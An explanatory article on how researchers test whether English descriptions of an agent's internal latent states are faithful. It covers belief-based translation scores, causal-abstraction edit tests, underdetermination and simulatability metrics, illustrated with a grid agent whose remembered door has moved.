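# Testing whether natural-language descriptions of an agent's internal states are faithful

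## What is being described, and what would make a description faithful

Many machine-learning systems that play games, control robots or predict video store what they have learned about their surroundings as long lists of numbers. Several recent methods turn those numbers into English sentences, so that a person can read what a system has detected, predicts or plans at a given moment. Such a description is faithful if it is true of the internal state and of the part that state plays in the system's behaviour. A fluent description may still be unfaithful, because a language model can write a sensible account of almost any scene. Nobody can check the text by reading the numbers directly, so researchers have devised indirect tests. They have tried most of these tests on language models, and systems that have never processed words are a harder case.

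### Agents and their latent states

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly chooses actions in an environment and learns from the rewards that follow. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard formal model, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after a given action, and a reward function. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns either one action to each state, π(s) = a, or probabilities to all the actions, π(a | s). Often the agent receives only a partial observation of the state, such as the few squares of a maze around it or the current image from a camera.

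An agent that sees only part of its world needs a memory. A learned function φ, usually a neural network, compresses the agent's history of observations and actions into a vector zₜ = φ(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), called the latent state, or latent. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) starts from the same formula and turns it into a world model by adding a learned rule p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ) for how the latent will change if the agent takes a particular action. The agent can then try out actions internally before it takes one. In a common design, described in the textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the latent has a deterministic part that carries memory from step to step and a random part that captures uncertainty.

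Kim argues that a latent is better when it preserves what its task requires and discards what interferes, and that preserving more information does not in itself make it better. A latent can support good predictions of future images without containing the distinctions the agent needs for choosing actions, or support good choices without most of the visual detail. Anyone describing a latent therefore has to allow for the possibility that it does not represent an object in plain sight.

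A language model can answer questions about itself or write out its reasoning, which an investigator can then check for honesty or accuracy, but a maze agent outputs only moves. The nearest thing to a self-report from such an agent is probably the nonverbal one in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). To find out where the maze agents took various objects to be, the researchers had to attach an extra output layer to the agents' memory network and train it to produce a map of probabilities over the grid for each object. The paper notes that these reports are "not causal" to the policy; they are read from the same hidden state that the policy uses.

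### Where the sentences come from

A second language model, the describer, has to write the sentences. Researchers copy the latent vector out of the running system, insert it into the describer where a word's vector would normally go, and prompt the describer to put the content into English. Some describers do this without further training. Others learn from questions with known answers, or from how well another model can rebuild the vector from the text, as in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

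In that work at Anthropic, and in most work like it, the system under study is itself a language model and the describer starts out as a copy of it, so the two initially share a numerical code. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), who call the describer a verbalizer in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, point out that when the two models differ, researchers have to fit a map from one model's vectors to the other's or train the describer directly on the studied model's vectors. This is always the case for an agent that has learned only from pixels and rewards. Its describer has a language and a great deal of general knowledge that the agent never had. The describer needs that knowledge to write a readable sentence, but can also use it to add content that the agent's latent does not contain.

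### A door that has moved

A small example makes the possibilities easier to keep apart. An agent on a grid has to reach a door. Some steps ago it saw the door on its left. Since then the door has moved to the right, out of the agent's view. The latent still holds "door left", and the agent steps left. The latent also holds a battery level of 60; if the level fell below 20, the agent would turn back to its charger. Lava lies to the right and plays no part in this step: without the lava the agent would step left all the same. Four descriptions are on offer:

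- (A) It expects the door on the left and is heading there.
- (B) The door is on the right.
- (C) It is about to step left.
- (D) It steps left to keep away from the lava.

Here, "expects" means that the latent represents a door on the left and that the policy acts on this representation. The word implies nothing about whether the agent has experiences.

This situation is ordinary for agents with memory and a limited view. *Machine Theory of Mind* describes an experiment that created it deliberately, using agents that could see only a five-by-five window of squares. An agent had to visit a certain square before collecting its preferred object, and when it arrived there was a one-in-ten chance that the objects in the maze would instantly change places. If the agent could see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back towards the place where it had last seen its object. A swap outside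 its view did not change its internal state or its policy at the next step, and it set off for the old location.

### The world, the latent and the cause

When a describer is asked about an agent, its sentences can describe the world, the world as the agent's latent represents it, or what caused the agent to act. English wording does little to distinguish these. A describer might say "the door is on the right" and "it expects the door on the left" in the same tone, although only the second is a claim about the agent.

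Developmental psychologists use the Sally-Anne test, which *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) describes, to separate the state of the world from a belief about it. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who has watched this is then asked where Sally will look for her marble and where the marble really is (the reality question). Description B correctly answers the reality question about the door, but it is wrong as a report of the latent because nothing in the latent corresponds to a door on the right.

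This way of talking assumes that a latent can hold something false, which is not obvious. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reviews a philosophical tradition that explains representation as carrying information, in the way smoke carries information about fire. On Fred Dretske's strict version, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true, so no latent could carry "door left" once the door has gone. Looser versions allow for error, and a faithful description needs one of them because investigators are often looking for errors. Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, also requires that the system use the information for its task.

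That requirement makes causes matter, because a latent holds many things at once and only some of them affect a given step. "The battery is at 60" would be a true report of the grid agent's latent, but it would not explain why the agent went left rather than right. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying a state from explaining it. Their example is a description with two clauses. The first links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second adds that in this state the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first clause is enough to identify the state. The second gives the state a role in the model's behavior, and it could be false even if the first were true. Description D has the same weakness, because the lava and the step to the left are both real but the connection between them is invented.

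Research on these questions often uses probes and latent edits, which support different conclusions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a chosen fact from the latent alone. If it succeeds, the fact can be recovered from the latent. In a latent edit, researchers change the vector while the agent runs. If behaviour changes as expected, that is evidence that the edited content plays a causal role.

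Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both on an agent without language. The agent has no explicit world model and plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. For each square, the probes took the 32 numbers for that square in one layer of the agent's memory and predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, or push a box off it, and in which direction. They did far better than probes given only the visible board, which suggests that the agent's memory holds a plan and that the probes were not just computing one from the board position.

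Bush and colleagues then added the probes' direction vectors to the memory, in levels with a short route and a long one, to try to make the agent take the long route, which it would normally avoid. For the agent's own path this worked in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer, against roughly 30 per cent with vectors from untrained probes. For the paths of boxes it worked in 56 to 81 per cent, against 4 to 32 per cent. The probes alone would have supported a description such as "the memory contains a route", but the edits were needed to support "the agent goes this way because of that route", and they support it less firmly for boxes.

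### Faithful, plausible, useful, confabulated

Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful when it gives a state the role that the state actually plays in producing the output. In the grid example, only description A comes close. It matches the latent's content and names the content that sends the agent left. It is accurate even though the door is not on the left, because it makes no claim about where the door is.

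Description A leaves out the battery. At a level of 60, the omission doesn't affect predictions of the next step, but at a level of 21, someone relying on A would soon be surprised to see the agent turn round. Whether this makes A unfaithful depends on how strict the standard is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue against an all-or-nothing standard in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, because any interpretation is an approximation that loses information, and a determined critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's real reasoning. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. This graded standard seems right for sentences about latents, which are far shorter than the vectors they describe. Faithfulness also depends on what the description is for, since A is detailed enough to predict the next step but not the next fifty.

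Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people. In one of their examples, a text generator learns from explanations written by humans, so its training favours plausibility but does not ensure faithfulness. They also suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when, for example, a judge relies on it to understand a prediction of reoffending. In the grid world, a person who sees the whole board will tend to find B and D convincing because both fit what that person sees, while A can look like the describer's mistake.

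A description can also be useful without being faithful. B is just what someone trying to reach the door needs. C is correct and might help a person standing to the agent's left, but it only names an action that the next moment would reveal anyway. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a more troubling case, in which a system highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would always misstate which words the model had relied on.

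Confabulation is a term from psychology. Šekrst and Geld cite Nisbett and Wilson's classic argument that people often explain their choices from general beliefs about how such choices are made, without access to the process itself. In the choice-blindness experiments of Johansson and colleagues, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen picture for the other. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The experimenters could tell this only because they had their own record of the original choice.

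The literature on describers usually uses "confabulation" in a narrower sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply it to verifiably false claims about the input text, as when a passage mentions a dynasty and the description names a king who does not appear in it. A more useful definition for agents is a fluent description whose content comes from somewhere other than the latent. Li and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The describer may recover the input and restate it, or it may answer from its own general knowledge. They contrast both with privileged information, which is available from a system's internals but not from its inputs or outputs. For example, when a language model has read a text about someone called Alice, a describer might find her country of origin in the model's internal state, or it might recover only her name and supply a country from its own knowledge.

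By this definition, B is a confabulation if a describer offers it as a report of the latent, even though it is true of the world. So is D, whose content could come from the visible board or from the common knowledge that lava in games should be avoided. A confabulation can also be correct by luck. If the door had not moved, a describer that looked only at the board could have written description A, and it would have matched the latent without being based on it.

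Checking for that kind of luck requires access to the latent that does not depend on the description, and every available form of access is indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem for this reason. The existing tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

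## What a correct translation must preserve

Researchers can test whether a sentence is a good translation of a vector only once they have decided what the translation should preserve. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, faced this decision with pairs of agents that had learned to cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one of their games, two simulated cars that cannot see each other have to cross an intersection without colliding. At every step, each car sends a vector of 64 numbers. The agents develop this code during training, guided only by a shared reward. A car might be reporting its exact coordinates or only that it has entered the intersection, and nobody can tell which from the numbers. Like a maze agent's latent, these vectors come from a system that has never processed words. However, a message also has a recipient, which gives a translator more information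 to use.

People who build translation systems for human languages usually train them on texts that exist in both languages, but no such texts exist for these vectors. Recording what people say in the same situations would not produce matching texts, because a person and an agent may communicate different things about the same intersection.

### Beliefs and actions

Andreas and colleagues consider two accounts of what a message means. On the belief-based account, which they call semantic, the meaning is what a listener can infer from the message about the speaker's situation. This is the probability distribution p(s | m, c), where s is what the speaker observes, m is the message and c is what the listener observes. On the action-based account, which they call pragmatic, the meaning is the behaviour the message causes in the listener, p(u | m, c), where u is the listener's action.

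An example with three shapes shows how the two accounts differ. The shapes are a large hexagon, a small shape that also has many sides, and a large shape with few sides. One language has a name for each shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. The speaker secretly receives one shape, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size.

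Suppose the speaker's word is "hexagon". If it is translated as "many", the listener knows that the shape is one of two but has to guess the lever. Translating it as "few" makes the listener certain of the wrong shape but leads them to pull the right lever. A translator who wants the right action every time therefore has to give the listener a false belief. Andreas and colleagues chose the belief-based account because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. The same account suits descriptions of latents, because a description that misinforms its reader is unfaithful even if the reader then acts correctly.

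### A score for translations

To compare an English phrase w with a message m, Andreas and colleagues use the score

q(m, w) = E[ KL( β(m, c) ‖ β(w, c) ) ].

Here β(m, c) is the belief p(s | m, c) that the message induces, and β(w, c) is the belief that the phrase induces. Both are computed with Bayes' rule, which multiplies how common each situation is by how likely a speaker is to produce the message or phrase in that situation, then rescales the results to add up to one. For agents, the speaker probabilities come from the policy, and for people they come from a small network fitted to records of human speakers.

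KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(β ‖ β′) = Σₛ β(s) log(β(s)/β′(s)), which measures how far the phrase's belief departs from the message's belief. It is zero when the beliefs are identical and infinite when the phrase rules out a situation the message allows. E is an average over the situations in which speakers would plausibly produce both m and w. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest q. In the shapes example, if all three shapes are equally common, "many" diverges from "hexagon" by log 2 (about 0.69), and "few" diverges infinitely.

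Proposition 1 in *Translating Neuralese* bounds the reward that can be lost when a translator attends only to beliefs. If q is at most D, a rational listener who hears the translation has an expected reward at most √(2D) below that of a listener who shares the speaker's language. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if the divergence is at most D, the probabilities that the two beliefs give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward of any action also differs by at most √(D/2) between the two beliefs. This error can enter twice, once in the listener's estimate for the action it should have taken and once in its estimate for the action it takes instead, so the total loss is at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

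Suppose a message leaves the listener evenly undecided between two situations, and its translation makes the odds 60 to 40. The divergence is about 0.02, so the loss is at most about √0.04 = 0.2, where 1 is the highest possible reward. The guarantee weakens quickly as the divergence grows. At D = 0.5 the bound reaches 1 and no longer excludes a total loss, and the divergence for "many" in the shapes example is already higher than that. A large divergence also doesn't imply a large loss, since "few" earns the full reward with an infinite divergence.

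The proposition assumes an idealised game with one message and one action. The reward depends only on that action and on what the two players observe, and the listener always picks the action with the highest expected reward given its belief. Andreas and colleagues offer the proposition as a source of intuition. It doesn't cover an agent that acts for hundreds of steps and whose early mistakes change what it sees later.

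### What happened in the games

Andreas and colleagues tried the score on three tasks. In one, a speaker had to identify one of two colours. In another, the speaker had to identify one of two bird photographs. The third was the driving game, for which they collected human messages by recording nearly 400 games between pairs of crowd workers. To test whether a translation conveyed the right belief, they gave a listener the translated message and two candidate situations, and asked which one the message came from. A simple statistical model stood in for the human listener. Its choices matched real people's 83 per cent of the time for colours and 77 per cent for birds and driving.

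Belief matching did better on colours and birds than both random phrases and a direct method that picks the phrase people most often use where the agent sends m. With colours, the simulated listener did slightly better on the agents' translated messages than on messages from human speakers. Andreas and colleagues take this to mean that the agents had found a more effective way of describing colours and that the translation preserved it.

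The driving results were much weaker. The listener picked the right situation 57 per cent of the time with belief-matched English, 50 per cent with random phrases and 45 per cent with the direct method. An agent listening to another agent in their own code reached 85 per cent, so the English lost most of what the vectors conveyed. To test behaviour, the experimenters replayed a person's recorded moves and messages and translated the messages for an agent in the other car. These games succeeded 67 per cent of the time with belief matching and 64 per cent with random translations, so task success alone barely distinguished the two.

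Translation is difficult partly because human language may not make the same distinctions as the agent. The method could choose only from phrases that people had already used, so when none of them made the agent's distinction, it chose the one that induced the closest belief, such as "many" for a message that meant "hexagon". A describer that writes whole sentences can be more precise, because it can combine words into "a large shape with six sides". But it may still have to approximate, and a reader can't tell from a fluent sentence how much it has left out.

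The score does have an advantage when the right phrase exists but is rare. Proposition 2 covers a case in which people follow several strategies, each with its own messages, and only one strategy matches the agent's. Belief matching finds that strategy's phrases even if people rarely use them, while the direct method favours whatever people usually say in that situation. A describer that defaults to the usual remark about a scene makes the same mistake.

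### Editing and describing in either order

Andreas and colleagues suggest extending their approach to any network in which one part encodes information and another decodes it. The grid agent's latent would then be a message from the layers that process its observations to the layers that choose its step. The score would work well in the moved-door case because it takes into account every occasion on which this latent arises. The door is usually on the left on those occasions, so "door left" scores better than description B, "the door is on the right", even though B is true this time.

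The score doesn't measure whether the policy uses the information. The belief β is what an ideal observer could infer from the vector, and Andreas and colleagues acknowledge that agents do not in general compute it. A sentence about the battery could lower q even at a step where the battery doesn't affect the policy's action. The theory of causal abstraction offers a criterion that takes this use into account.

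Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define when a simple causal model is an accurate simplification of a complicated one such as a neural network. They use a map τ from states of the network to states of the simple model, and a map ω from changes in the network to changes in the simple model. The simplification is exact if, for every change i that ω covers,

τ(result of making change i in the network) = result of making change ω(i) in the simple model.

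Their example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The simple model checks each pair and then compares the results. If the first pair matches and the second does not, the answer is "false". The experimenter runs the network on such an input, but sets the part aligned with the first check to the values it has on another input, one whose first pair does not match. If the network works like the simple model, its answer should change to "true". Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions on which the network and the model give the same answer.

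For descriptions of a latent, the describer d takes the place of τ. Let d(z) be the description of latent z, e an edit to the latent, and e* the corresponding edit to the text. The criterion becomes d(e(z)) = e*(d(z)), where "=" means that the two texts have the same content, even if the wording differs. The agent's behaviour must also change as the edited text implies. This requires a description definite enough to edit in this way. Description A, "it expects the door on the left and is heading there", can serve as a small causal model with one variable, the expected position of the door, and one rule, to step towards it. Changing "left" to "straight ahead" in the text should give the same description as editing the latent and running the describer again, and the agent should then step straight ahead.

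This criterion distinguishes between descriptions that can't be told apart by prediction alone. Description D, "it steps left to keep away from the lava", correctly predicts the next step but gives the wrong reason for it. The table shows what A and D each imply would happen if someone edited the grid agent's latent in various ways.

| Edit to the latent | What the agent does | Prediction from A | Prediction from D |
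|---|---|---|---|
| None | steps left | left | left |
| Remove the lava | steps left | left | no reason to go left |
| Put the door straight ahead | steps straight ahead | straight ahead | left |
| Lower the battery from 60 to 15 | turns back to its charger | left | left |

Without edits, A and D are equally good. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about LIME, which explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its outputs on similar inputs. LIME gives identical explanations for two systems that behave identically, even if they work differently inside. Experiments with latent edits can expose this difference, which scores for predicting unedited behaviour cannot reveal on their own.

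### Faithfulness by degrees

In the last row of the table, description A also fails. An all-or-nothing criterion would reject it along with D, although it passes the tests that edit the lava and the door. Geiger and colleagues therefore define an approximate version. Using it requires choosing how to measure the similarity between the two results, how often to test each kind of edit, and how to combine the similarities into one number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes interchange intervention accuracy as a graded measure of this kind of faithfulness. A scores well if testers seldom edit the battery and badly if they mostly lower it below 20, so the score means little unless the researchers also report which edits they made. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work in which faithfulness scores, obtained by disabling parts of a network, varied greatly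 with seemingly insignificant changes in method.

Under the graded standard that Jacovi and Goldberg propose, description A could count as faithful when the battery is well above 20, but not when it is below 20. They also argue that faithfulness should be measured without human judgements of an explanation's quality. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it matches the model's reasoning, because if they already understood that reasoning they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject scoring explanations against correct answers supplied by people, since an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. An annotator who used the door's true position in the grid world as the correct answer would mark description A wrong and B right. The rule still allows people to use a description to predict the agent's action,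 because their prediction can be checked against what the agent does.

### Several accounts of the same behaviour

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that behave the same way. They leave open whether the assumption is sound. It seems to be false for descriptions of latents. A second grid agent could have memorised "turn left at the third square" and retained nothing about doors. If the door was to the left of the third square in every test maze, the two agents would take the same steps every time, but a faithful describer should still describe them differently.

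Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible accounts. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states this formally. Let o be everything that observers record and z the hidden state. Any rule q(z | o) that assigns hidden states to observations gives a joint distribution p(o) q(z | o), and summing out z always returns the same p(o). (This q is unrelated to the translation score.) Unless something restricts the rule, the observations give no reason to prefer one assignment over another, however many of the same kind are collected. More mazes with the door to the left of the third square would not separate the two agents, but a maze with the door somewhere else could, and so could an edit to the latent.

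Even after edits, some explanations remain tied. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 sub-networks that reproduced its output perfectly on their own, and each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also tested two different algorithms with interchange interventions. Both passed with perfect accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

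The number of explanations generally rose when Méloux and colleagues made the networks larger, and fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once. These are toy networks that don't use language or act in an environment, and nobody can list all the explanations of a large agent this way. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger systems might not have this problem, but they want to see that demonstrated.

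Someone who only wants to predict or control a system can reasonably use any of the explanations that fit equally well, as long as the system stays within the conditions under which they agree. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that such explanations can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data, and people often want a description of an agent because they are about to use it in new conditions.

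*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more serious problem with the causal criterion: under fairly weak assumptions, any network provably matches any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, untrained language models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on a task of identifying which person in a sentence receives something, given a flexible enough map. The criterion can rule out an algorithm only if researchers limit the map in advance, for example to linear functions.

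A describer is itself a large neural network, so it maps internal states to descriptions in a very complicated way. If its developers trained it until its descriptions passed the editing test, a pass might reflect the describer's flexibility and reveal little about the agent. It is safer to fix the describer and the list of edits before the test, and to run the same test on an agent with random weights. A good score on that agent would suggest that the describer can pass because of its own flexibility.

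## Can a reader predict the agent from the description?

A faithful description of the state that drives an agent should help people predict what the agent will do. To test this, researchers need a record of the agent's behaviour and a reader who makes predictions with and without the description. They don't need to edit the latent. They call the property simulatability, because the reader tries to simulate the agent. The reader can be a person but is a language model in most recent experiments. The result is harder to interpret than the test is to run, because a reader can predict correctly even when the description is unfaithful, and a faithful description can fail to improve the predictions.

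### Predictions with and without the description

For an agent like the one in the grid world, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a set of states from the agent's episodes and note which action the agent took in each.
2. Show the reader each state and ask which action the agent will take.
3. Show the reader the same state with the description and ask again.
4. Subtract the reader's accuracy in step 2 from its accuracy in step 3.

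The simulatability gain is the reader's accuracy in predicting the agent's actions with the descriptions, minus their accuracy without them. If the reader predicts 60 of 100 actions correctly without the descriptions and 75 with them, the gain is 15 percentage points. Without the subtraction, the describer would get credit for every action that the reader could have guessed from the state alone.

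A reader who is already right 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example this is 0.15/0.40 = 0.375, so the descriptions removed three-eighths of the reader's errors. A score of 1 means the reader predicts everything correctly, and a negative score means the descriptions mislead. The ratio is unstable when the reader makes few errors without the descriptions, because a small change in accuracy then changes the score a lot.

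The gain also depends on what else the reader can see. In the moved-door example, a reader who sees the whole board will probably predict a step to the right, where the door now is. Description A, "it expects the door on the left and is heading there", corrects this prediction. A reader who has followed the episode through the agent's limited view may already have worked out that the agent last saw the door on the left, and A would then not improve their prediction. The description is equally faithful in both cases, so a gain of zero may mean only that the reader already had the information in it.

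Some agents are also partly random. If a policy steps left with probability 0.7 and straight ahead with probability 0.3, no reader can expect to be right more than 70 per cent of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two language models. They sampled many answers to each question and calculated how well a reader would do by always predicting the most likely one. Such a reader would reach a normalised gain of 78 per cent for one model and 91 per cent for the other. Readers given the models' actual explanations reached about 35 per cent for both, so randomness explains only a minor part of the shortfall.

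### From the present action to altered situations

Descriptions A, C ("it is about to step left") and D ("it steps left to keep away from the lava") all do very well on this test. A reader who sees the whole board predicts "right" without a description and "left" with any of the three, and the agent does step left. Predicting the present action therefore cannot distinguish a report of what the agent expects (A) from an announcement of its next move (C) or an invented reason (D).

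In a harder version of the test, called counterfactual simulation, the reader uses the description of the original state to predict what the agent does in a different one. Suppose the investigator reruns the episode with the door straight ahead when the agent first sees it. As before, the door then moves to the right, out of the agent's view. The reader sees both episodes, learns that the agent stepped left in the original, and has to predict what it does in the new one, where it steps straight ahead.

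A reader who has description A can infer that the agent is heading for where it last saw the door, and so predicts the step correctly. C only repeats an action the reader already knows from the original episode, so it cannot improve the prediction. D draws the reader's attention to the lava, which is still on the right, so the reader wrongly predicts another step left.

The result depends heavily on which changes the investigator makes. If most of them leave the agent's action the same, a reader can score well by repeating the original action. Setting the battery level to 15 would expose what A leaves out, but only if the investigator thinks of trying it. Very large changes make the test unfairly hard, because predicting the outcome requires knowledge that no description of the original state could supply. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, in which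 a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea one. The reader then has to predict how the model would answer if asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation may be perfectly faithful, but it gives no information about how the model would judge the weight of a dollar bill. Moving the grid agent to a maze with keys and locks would be an equally unfair test of A.

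A single change to the agent's surroundings may affect many parts of the latent at once. Such changes are less precise than latent edits for locating the cause of an action, but an investigator can make them even without access to the agent's internals.

### Descriptions that give the action away

Researchers who can test only the present action can still check how much of the gain comes from descriptions that give the action away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a score for this in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, using language models that answered questions and explained their answers. They trained a separate language model as the reader and randomly hid either the question or the explanation during training, so that the same model could make predictions from the question, the explanation, or both.

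In their definition, an explanation leaks if the reader can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. They calculate the gain separately for explanations that leak and explanations that do not, then take the plain average of the two:

adjusted score = ½ (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

Suppose a describer produces 1,000 descriptions of the grid agent. 900 of them leak the action and raise the reader's accuracy by 30 points, while the 100 that don't leak it lower accuracy by 5 points. The raw gain is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × (−5) = 26.5 points, whereas the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (30 − 5)/2 = 12.5 points. Because most of the descriptions leak the action, the raw gain obscures the fact that the others are slightly misleading.

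The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, the reader predicted 92 per cent of the model's answers using explanations from one of the methods that Hase and colleagues tested. With explanations that people had written for their own answers, the reader predicted 90 per cent. After adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the human explanations scored 14.7.

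With equal weighting, a few odd cases can move the score noticeably when the non-leaking group is small. In the example with 1,000 descriptions, each non-leaking description counts nine times as much as a leaking one. The non-leaking group is often small. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85 per cent of the time on the common-sense questions and about 97 per cent on a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another.

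They do not treat leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often makes its conclusion obvious. Someone who reads only description A, "it expects the door on the left and is heading there," will predict a step to the left, so A leaks by this definition, just as C and D do. All three fall in the same group and have the same gain. The adjusted score can therefore correct the overall result for a describer that mostly announces actions, but telling A from C requires an altered situation. A small action set makes the grouping even less reliable. With four possible moves, a reader who learns nothing from a description and guesses will be right a quarter of the time, and the description will then count as leaking.

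Three of the researchers also acted as readers for 600 cases. Their judgements of leakage agreed fairly well with the model's (a rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the correlation was only 0.29 for whether an explanation had helped. Often the researchers were not confused by an explanation that confused the model, or they could predict the answer from the question alone when the model could not. A gain therefore depends on the reader as well as on the descriptions.

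### Rules in place of a reader

An investigator can avoid the reader's quirks by turning the text into rules that a computer can execute. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that do not use language in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. Three of their tasks are standard control tests: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar). In the fourth, agents tilt the antennas in a simulated mobile network.

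Terra and colleagues first recorded about 10,000 steps of each trained agent's states and actions. They divided each measurement, such as speed or signal strength, into levels from low to high, and grouped similar states together. For each action, they kept the combinations of levels under which the agent most often took it. A template turned these combinations into sentences, such as "the agent tilts an antenna upwards when interference is below medium and signal strength is low." They used a language model only to translate users' questions into database queries. They had also tried using language models to write the explanations, but the models dropped some of the information.

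To test the text, the researchers converted each stated condition back into a rule and weighted it by how often the agent had taken the action under that condition. The prediction for any state is the action with the most weight. If no condition fits, the prediction comes from the nearest one. Fidelity is the share of recorded steps on which the predicted action matches the agent's.

The rules with only two levels, "low" and "high", matched the agent on 73 per cent of steps in CartPole, 41 per cent in LunarLander, 75 per cent in MountainCar and 73 per cent in the antenna network, averaged over several settings. Finer levels and adjusted thresholds raised the match to 94 per cent in MountainCar and 80 per cent in the antenna network. These accuracies include matches that would occur by chance. In CartPole the agent can only push left or right, so the 73 per cent should be compared with the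 50 per cent that random guessing would achieve. Accuracy can also hide failures on rare actions. One set of two-level rules for MountainCar matched 88 per cent of steps, but its average success rate across the different actions was only 63 per cent.

Terra and colleagues then let the rules control the system in the three standard tasks and the antenna network. In CartPole, the rules earned on average about 17 per cent of the highest score, even though they agreed with the agent on most recorded steps. In control tasks, a few wrong actions at critical moments can ruin an episode. In the antenna network, however, rules that matched the agent on 70 per cent of steps earned 98 per cent of its average reward, while a set that matched 80 per cent earned only 91 per cent. The rules' performance is therefore a poor measure of how well they describe the agent, much as success in the driving game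 barely distinguished good translations from random ones.

Unlike the description of latents, this work summarises recorded behaviour, and its method never reads the agent's internal state. Terra and colleagues also measured fidelity on the same steps they had used to build the text, so the figures are little evidence of fidelity in new situations. The conditions can mention only what the recordings contain. A rule for the moved-door agent would need to include where the agent expects the door to be, which no record of the board contains.

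Converting text into rules could still be useful for descriptions of latents, because only a specific claim can be turned into a rule. "It heads for the place where it last saw the door" can be written as a rule and tested on a new episode. For "It is proceeding carefully", someone must first decide which actions count as careful. A human reader or a language model would make that decision without stating it, and the describer would be credited with any correct predictions that followed.

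### Language models that explain their own answers

Researchers have run the altered-situation test mainly on language models that explain their own answers. The models write these explanations as part of their ordinary output, without a describer that reads their latents, but the same test design can be used on agents.

Mayne and colleagues gave 18 language models short profiles and asked questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. A reader, which was one of five language models, then predicted the model's answer for a second profile from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features. The reader always saw both profiles and the model's original answer, and in one condition it also saw the explanation. The test covered 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven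 datasets.

Automatic edits can produce medically impossible patients, and taking the second profile from real data avoids this. For an agent, one would similarly search its recorded episodes for pairs of states that differ in only one or two respects. This is safer than pasting in objects to create scenes that the agent would never meet.

The explanations improved readers' predictions for every model, on average by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11 to 37 per cent after normalisation. The normalised gain varied widely between subjects, from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diagnosing diabetes. Some explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest model and 6 to 9 per cent for the larger commercial ones.

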